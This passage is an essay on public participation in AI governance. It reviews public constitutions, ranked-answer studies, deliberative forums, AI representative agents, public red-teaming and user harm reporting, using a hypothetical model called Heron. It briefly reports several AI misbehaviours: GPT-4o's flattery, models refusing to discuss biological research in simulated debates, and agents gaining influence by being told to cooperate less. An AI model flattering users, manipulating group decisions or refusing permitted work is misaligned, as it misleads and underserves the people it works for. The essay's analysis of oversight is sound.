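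*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection, since a large group can't outvote a smaller one that Polis has identified, but a minority too small to form its own group isn't protected. The method also favours statements almost everyone already accepts. If half the public would take a certain risk to get Heron's benefits and half would not, no rule on that risk could score well, even though a company needs guidance on exactly this kind of question.

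The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the public's model showed less bias across nine social categories. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse. The experiment shows that public input needn't make a model worse, but it had little effect on Anthropic's products. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released.

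### Ranking answers for OpenAI

OpenAI tried a different method on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four possible replies to each and explaining their ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

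Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The process affected company policy more directly than Anthropic's experiment did. But OpenAI never asked the participants whether they approved of the proposed changes. It also acknowledged that the participants had judged each reply in isolation. Someone might accept an erotic story without having thought about how a rule allowing such stories would affect children.

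Two things weaken the 80% figure as evidence. OpenAI picked the prompts, and the model doing the ranking had already been trained on human preference data, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec.

### Meta's forums and the wider industry

Meta has used Deliberative Polls more than any other developer discussed here. Its 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a university news page. Democracy Technologies, a news site, reported that participants considered which principles should guide how chatbots give advice and interact with people. Meta held further forums on AI agents in 2024 and the glasses in 2025.

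In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in a forum on AI agents for 503 people in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to these uses if the agent had to get a person's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than guess.

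These preferences are sensible, and a company could build them into a product. But Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, a summary updated four months later, doesn't name any product that changed. Cohere's chief AI officer said the discussions had reinforced the importance of things the company already focused on. The panel may have confirmed a good plan, but it is hard to tell whether the company would have ignored the panel if it had disagreed.

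### Sending an AI to the meeting

Deliberation takes time that most people don't have. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether an AI representative could do some of the deliberating for them. In their preregistered study, 746 Americans divided a budget among four priorities within an AI safety topic. On privacy, for example, the choices included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

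Each participant tried three methods in random order. In one, they joined a discussion themselves, with four AI agents playing the other members. In another, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated taking part directly 7.6 on average, having a representative 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

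Anthis and colleagues say that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, as measured by a longer questionnaire. On the simple ratings, representatives closed only a little over half the gap. They did better on fairness, closing 82% of the gap, and the remaining difference from direct participation was small enough to be due to chance.

People also changed their own budgets slightly more after speaking for themselves (15.4 percentage points on average) than after sending a representative (13.9). Someone who sends a representative misses part of the discussion that might have changed their mind.

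In almost 6,000 other discussions, with simulated people instead of real ones, agents had more influence over the budget when instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. A campaign group could teach its supporters to give such instructions. About 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that representatives could one day discuss confidential information that a company can't show to the public. That would help with a model like Heron, but its critics would have to trust an agent's account of a discussion they hadn't attended and evidence they couldn't see. The study measured how people felt about each method, not whether it produced a better budget. No participant took part in a discussion with other humans, and participants split evenly when asked to compare that with sending an agent.

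### How close did any of this come to dangerous capabilities?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's participants shaped how a model answers people, and Meta's panels and the industry forum gave companies opinions about products. None of them decided whether a model had reached a capability threshold, whether its safeguards were adequate or whether to release it.

The budget study came closest in subject, since some of its simulated discussions failed when the models refused to discuss biological research. But the budget was an exercise that no developer had to act on. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a panel on legislation in October 2025, but the panel considered a Colorado law on software that makes decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare, not one on the most capable models.

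Rules about behaviour can affect safety. If the public's constitution included a rule that Heron must never help with an attack, that could prevent some harm. But a thousand people voting on the rule can't determine whether a criminal could persuade Heron to break it.

### Public red-teaming

People can help with that question by red-teaming the model themselves, which means trying to make it fail in order to find its weaknesses. At the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make eight language models misbehave and produced more than 17,000 conversations. Organisers have since run smaller events, including one in Tulsa in 2024 that also explored how Black residents might use AI in everyday life.

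A successful attack is easier to verify than most complaints, because anyone can read what the model wrote. Lay people can also know things that professional testers don't. A nurse knows how hospital staff write to one another, so she might get Heron to draft a more convincing fraudulent email than an engineer could.

A failed attack shows much less than a successful one, because most visitors to such an event have under an hour, while a criminal might spend months. Some participants were complete beginners, and one in Tulsa compared the experience to giving caviar to a baby. A student worried that companies were getting valuable data from participants for free. The organisers also choose the model and the tasks. People who test models on their own have more freedom, but in the United States they have risked losing their accounts or being sued for breaking the terms of service.

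### Adding up users' reports

After a model is released, millions of people test it by using it. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that users report harmful experiences to a body that looks for patterns and acts on them. They base this on the American system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Doctors noticed heart inflammation in some people who had received a COVID-19 vaccine, and analysis of reports to the system later helped show that the extra risk was concentrated among younger men.

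Open reporting is much better than a panel at finding rare faults. If Heron gives dangerous advice to one user in 10,000, a random panel of 300 users has only a 3% chance of including anyone affected. But if ten million people use Heron and only 2% of those affected complain, the company will still get 20 reports.

Social media is a poor way to judge AI problems because those that are easy to show get more attention. GPT‑4o's flattery was easy to demonstrate and often funny, so complaints spread within days. Accounts of users who developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation appeared mostly as long personal stories on Reddit. Dai and colleagues suspect this is one reason OpenAI responded less decisively to the delusions, though they accept that delusions are also harder to fix.

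Reports still need careful interpretation. If people over 65 make up 10% of Heron's users but send 30% of the reports, they report at almost four times the rate of everyone else. Heron may be failing them more often, or they may be more willing to fill in a form. Checking a random sample of conversations, with users' permission, could help distinguish between these explanations.

Who collects the reports also matters. A developer knows when it changed the model and can fix the model quickly, but it may ignore what it learns. An outside body can go to the press or a regulator, but it sees only what users send. No such reporting system can help with a model the public hasn't used yet.

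### Who chooses the question?

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on federal programmes for American cities, thought officials often used participation to avoid sharing power. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she placed manipulation and therapy at the bottom of an eight-rung ladder because they only pretend to involve people. The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation, in which people may be heard but officials still decide. Citizens gain real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

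The company exercises described above belong on the middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder. Cohen and Suzor, drawing on Arnstein, object that companies keep control of participation, and the experiments support their objection. Anthropic discarded a statement because it couldn't be implemented through training. OpenAI chose the prompts. Meta's panel could say who should control the glasses, but nobody asked it whether Meta should sell them. A company can then cite the panel as proof that it consulted everyone.

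Ovadya and colleagues see these early efforts as an imperfect start. Their "Democracy Levels" framework rates how much power an organisation has handed over, and they illustrate it with rules on AI persuasion. At level 0, the company writes the rules alone. At level 1, it asks a panel for advice but needn't follow it. At level 2, the panel writes the rules, and they take effect unless the company rejects them through a procedure it fixed beforehand. At level 3, the company can't reject them. At level 4, an event such as a planned release automatically triggers a new binding process. At level 5, democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes.

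One paper puts Anthropic's constitution experiment and Meta's forums at level 1. It argues that Anthropic could have reached level 2 by announcing in advance how it would edit the public's statements and on what grounds it could refuse them.

This answers part of Cohen and Suzor's objection, because it turns a vague promise to listen into one that a watchdog can check. Level 4 would also take some control of the agenda away from the company. If OpenAI had committed to holding a panel before changing its list of tracked dangers, it would have had to hold one before dropping persuasion.

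But the company still decides whether to make the commitment, and may not keep it. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit the proposals of a French citizens' convention on climate "without filter" to parliament or voters, or to apply them directly. The 150 members made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, the government weakened others, and the members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. A developer under pressure from investors would have at least as much reason to back out, so making a panel's decisions binding probably requires a law.

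Giving a panel more power isn't always better either. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an organisation to a badly informed panel is risky. If Heron's panel had heard only from the head of testing, a level 3 decision would have turned his mistakes into company policy.

### Questions that suit a panel

No one seems to have tested a panel against open criticism on the same AI decision. A developer could do so by giving a panel a draft safety policy with several deliberate flaws and separately publishing the draft for comment. Open critics would probably find more of the flaws, because anyone with the relevant knowledge could point one out, while a panel can only use what its members know and what its organisers think to show them.

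Panels can better show what a population would accept. If 900 of 1,000 people who write to Heron's developer oppose the release, the company learns mostly that opponents are more likely to write. If 60% of a random panel of 300 oppose it after hearing both sides, the share of the whole population who would oppose it after the same process is probably within about six points of that, as long as the people who agreed to serve were typical.

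Ovadya and colleagues think the case for a democratic process is strongest when a decision seriously affects outsiders who can't easily avoid the effects. Their example is setting the safety standards a model must meet before release. A panel could help with the part of that decision that concerns society's aims, such as what chance of a deadly attack is too high. It could not tell whether Heron's score of 70% understates its abilities, and it would be far too slow to decide whether to shut Heron down during an attack.

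So a panel on Heron should meet before the company has trained it. The members would have months to discuss a limit on risk, they would need no secret test results, and the company could not yet frame the question to suit a model it was eager to sell. The members could also say what would make them reconsider. Anyone who later thought Heron exceeded the limit could object in public, even if they weren't on the panel.
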